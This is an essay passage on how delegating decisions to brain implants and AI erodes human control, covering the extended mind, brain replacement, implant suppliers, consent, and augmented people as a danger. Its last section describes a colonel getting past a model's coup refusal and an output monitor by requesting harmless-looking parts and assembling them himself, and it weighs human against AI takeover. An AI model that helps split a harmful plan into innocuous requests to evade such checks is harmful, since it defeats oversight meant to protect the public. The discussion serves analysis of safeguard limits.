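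At 50%, the result depends on which plans the implant leaves out. If it draws its 32 plans at random, they include the mayor's favourite one month in 32, but if it has learned her wishes well, they always do. Either way she sees a long and varied list, so she may not notice the difference.

Even when the implant does 99% of the selecting, the mayor's wishes can still settle the outcome, provided the implant has learned them accurately and notices when they change. Ashby did only about 6% of the selecting needed to find his plumber's telephone number, and nobody would say that his secretary chose the plumber. But Ashby could check the number by dialling it. The mayor no longer forms her own plan to compare with the implant's, so she rejects only the plans that look wrong at a glance.

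Her wishes could therefore prevail at any of these percentages, but as she moves from 1% to 99%, she loses the means of finding out when they don't. She will probably move in that direction anyway, because as the implant improves, more of her rejections are mistakes. Chess players stopped overruling their engines for the same reason. Something similar can happen to a person who leads the work at first. In his announcement of the Riemann proof, Alpöge wrote that he had guided the approach but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

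The points so far would apply equally to a mayor using a laptop, but an implant that writes to the brain could also change what she wants. Fahim (2017), in *When artificial intelligence meets human stupidity*, imagines someone making an intuitive decision while a connected machine selects a different answer. The machine then suppresses activity in certain brain regions, and the person's decision changes. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) warns that an AI layer acting on brain data could shape people's thinking in ways they might not notice.

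The mayor can look away from a screen, but she would experience a preference produced by an implant as her own second thoughts. Testing whether spending changes when her wishes change would no longer show who decides, because her wishes and the spending would always match. Today's brain stimulation is far too crude to make anyone prefer roads to schools, though it can already affect behaviour in less specific ways.

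### The extended mind

A defender of implants could answer that the implant is part of the mayor, so when it decides, she decides. In their 1998 philosophy paper *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers argued that thinking doesn't have to happen inside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players use the button partly to work out whether the shape will fit.

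Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call that thinking. But the implant does the same job as the button, and being inside the skull seems a poor reason to treat it differently.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

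Keith Butler, another philosopher, objected that the notebook is only a tool because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that, by the same test, if the frontal lobes made the final decision, the rest of the brain would not be part of the mind either. A person's memories don't make the final decision, yet it would be odd to leave them out of the person.

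That is a good reply about what belongs to a mind, but it is less reassuring about control. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts what he reads in it more or less automatically. Clark writes that such information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", so he doesn't count searching Google on a phone as part of the mind. The more carefully the mayor checks her implant, the weaker the case for counting it as part of her. If she trusts it as she trusts her memory, it becomes part of her, but she no longer supervises it.

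According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark has since recommended "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of being as careful about what one delegates to AI as about what one lets into one's own mind. This habit might ease the conflict. The mayor could spend one day a month working without the implant and comparing her choices with its own, then trust it for the rest of the month. This would catch a fault that affects ordinary decisions, but it would miss an objection that arises only once in several years.

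Clark and Chalmers also noted that Otto had consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They weren't sure that a belief needs such a history. For control, that history seems to matter most, because Otto's notebook contains his own past judgements, whereas the mayor's implant would produce conclusions she had never considered.

*AI as IA* (2025) considers a man who leaves weighty ethical choices to an AI adviser. If the adviser is part of his mind, he is reasoning for himself. But if he can only repeat the device's reasons, he has arguably failed to develop an important part of himself. The paper also allows that an adviser could enrich someone's moral thinking instead of replacing it. The mayor could find out which her implant had done by switching it off and trying to defend the budget at a public meeting.

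### Replacing parts of the brain

The extended mind adds to a person, but the philosopher Susan Schneider worries about devices that take something away. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she describes a shop in 2040 that sells brain enhancements. Its most ambitious product, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

Schneider gives two reasons not to replace much of the brain with microchips. The first, which she calls "brain drain", is that a person may need a working brain to exist, in which case someone who replaces too much of it will at some point die. The second is that microchips may be unable to support consciousness, the felt experience of seeing a page or hearing a noise. Someone who had the replacement could then stop being conscious, perhaps without anybody else noticing.

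If she is right, human control could end without a machine taking it. The mayor's office would keep issuing budgets in the mayor's name and style, but the person whose wishes they were supposed to serve would be gone.

Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Clark argues on these grounds that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. In 1995 Chalmers applied the idea to consciousness by imagining surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves the same throughout. If consciousness faded, the person would still reason soundly and sincerely describe seeing a bright red tomato, while experiencing almost nothing. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that the chips would preserve consciousness.

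The argument is persuasive for a perfect replacement, but nobody would pay for an enhancement that did exactly what their neurons already did. The thought experiment doesn't cover a chip that reasons in a new way, and the further the chip departs from the brain's methods, the less the argument applies.

Functionalism about consciousness doesn't settle whether the original person survives. Schneider argues that uploading a person would at best create a double. A computer could run the same scan twice, and two copies with identical memories couldn't both be the original. Replacing the brain gradually would produce only one successor, which makes survival easier to believe in but doesn't prove it.

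Schneider's argument is a much stronger objection to Merge than to an implant that leaves the brain intact. The mayor who consults a device still has all her neurons, even at 99%. But the argument also matters for whether humans can keep pace with AI. Schneider points out that if chips can't support consciousness, people who want to remain conscious will have to stop augmenting themselves at some point, while AI will have no such limit. She hopes tests will eventually show whether chips can be conscious, and says that until then she would stick to slow, biological enhancements.

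### Suppliers, updates and consent

Otto owns his notebook and can read every page, but an implant's user depends on a company for spare parts, software and protection from attackers. Clark reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a version of this worry as an objection to the extended mind. Sterelny argued that signals inside the body come from parts that evolved to cooperate, whereas anything outside it is open to sabotage and deception by other people.

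Clark and Chalmers pointed out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's memory too. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, while a company could change thousands of implants overnight with a software update.

Fahim warned in 2017 that somebody might hack, control or shut down a badly made link between brains and machines, though she cited no case of it. Heart implants show that the risk is real. That year, US regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, because an attacker close to a patient could have reprogrammed them by radio. Nobody had reported any harm. The makers of brain implants face the same difficult choice about whether to allow updates, which can fix vulnerabilities but also expose a device to anyone who gains control of the updates.

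Companies have already abandoned people with implants. Retinal implants made by the Californian company Second Sight gave more than 350 blind people some sight. The company stopped making them in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In 2022, the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris found that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts.

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that read her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication in time. The implant worked, but she had to have it removed when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband had tried to buy it and were ready to remortgage their house. She later told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that the device had become part of her.

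Leggett's implant gave warnings and left the decisions to her, yet losing it changed how she saw herself. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a system only supports a person's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off. Insolvency explains why NeuroVista ended its support, but it seems a weak justification for removing a device from someone who wanted to keep it. Governments could require companies to set aside money for maintenance before implanting the first device.

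Consent is harder to protect. A patient agrees to a device as it works on the day of the operation, but later updates may turn it into something different. Schneider worries that people will feel pressed to accept implants to stay competitive at work, and that companies could sell users' thoughts to the highest bidder. An implant that contributes to a person's reasoning would also contribute to their decision about whether to keep it.

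Doctors in the Netherlands faced a simple form of this problem. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man whose brain stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the stimulator off, he could think clearly but could hardly move. The doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, and he chose to have it switched on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. The mayor's doctors could also switch off her implant and ask her, but after years at 99% she might not be able to judge a complicated question without it.

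In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) argues that a machine can't raise the amount of valid consent a person can give. Kitamura assumes that the brain itself must do any thinking that determines whether consent is valid. If *H* is the brain's capacity and *F* is the flow of information between brain and machine, the capacity for consent is some function *g*(*H*, *F*) that rises with both. Since the brain has to handle everything in that flow, *F* can't exceed *H*, so the capacity for consent can't exceed *g*(*H*, *H*), however powerful the machine is.

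If the mayor needs an hour to understand a proposal well enough to agree to it, she can agree to about eight in a working day, whether the implant produces ten or ten thousand. She could approve broad policies instead, but then the implant would decide the details.

The conclusion follows from the assumption, but Clark and Chalmers deny that assumption. Kitamura's own solution also makes it somewhat harder to defend. The solution adds laboratory-grown brain tissue, which would raise *H* at some risk to the person's identity. It isn't obvious why new tissue should count as the user's own brain on the day surgeons attach it, while a chip she has relied on for twenty years does not.

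### Augmented people as a danger

An augmented person who stays fully in charge of the machine might still be a danger to everyone else. In *Cyborg Takeover*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that cyborgs will probably become dangerously capable before AI systems alone do. They use "cyborgs" to mean people whose thinking is closely integrated with AI, with or without an implant. They label the post "paranoid speculation".

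Their opening example is the Riemann proof. They were surprised that Alpöge and Claude found it before OpenAI, which has a professional mathematics team and had published the best earlier result towards it. One website credited ChatGPT with about four times as many mathematical results as Claude, and Alpöge seems to have worked on mathematics in his spare time. This fits the idea that the right person can help a model outperform its rivals. But this is only one result, and luck or a stronger unreleased model could also explain it.

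Soundar and alkjash also say that safeguards designed for AI alone won't be enough for cyborgs. For example, an army colonel who wants to stage a coup might have an AI model that refuses to help with coups. He could ask it for a duty roster, a speech about public order and a study of which bridges carry the most traffic, then put the pieces together himself. A monitor that reads the model's output would find nothing alarming. If alignment means doing what the user intends, better alignment would make the model more useful to him. A company also can't retrain the colonel or test him in a hundred simulated coups beforehand, as it could with a model.

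They add that a pause in AI research might not remove this danger, because more people would adopt the existing systems and the connections between people and AI would keep improving. This complicates the proposals of McCoy and of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to hold AI back while people become smarter.

In other ways a cyborg is easier to stop than an AI. The colonel has one body, needs sleep and fears prison, and societies have centuries of experience dealing with ambitious officers. But these limits are weaker if AI does the work of staff who could have refused his orders or informed on him.

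The opposing hope is that augmented people would use their ability to protect everyone else. *Cyborg Periods*, which proposed the term, describes such periods as a chance to steer what comes next. Both outcomes are possible at once, since the same tools would help a colonel and the officials trying to catch him. The officials would outnumber him, but he could choose when to act.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* questions whether rule by an augmented human would be better than rule by a machine. It argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. It concedes that later models may be less nice, because companies will train them more heavily to do profitable work. The comparison is also generous to AI, since we can infer little from a model's good manners in conversation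 about what it would do with absolute power. But it may be generous to humans too, because the people who seize power are not typical.

The philosopher Nick Agar argued in 2010 that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. He thought they would threaten other people's autonomy even if they meant well, because others would still live under the power of people they couldn't understand. Hughes (2026) replies in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that this argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement but strong against alien machine minds and the oligarchs building them.

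Hughes's answer works only if enhancement is gradual and democratic. Warwick expected a split society instead, and rapid enhancement makes a split more likely. People who must keep pace with an AI that improves every few months can't augment themselves gradually, and the first to get a powerful implant would have a long lead over the last.

The test of whether spending would change if someone's wishes changed can be applied to a city's voters as well as to its mayor. Suppose the mayor's implant does exactly what she wants, and she has used it to win every election, outwit the council and predict each protest. If she comes to prefer schools, the city moves money to them that month, but if only the voters come to prefer them, the spending stays the same.
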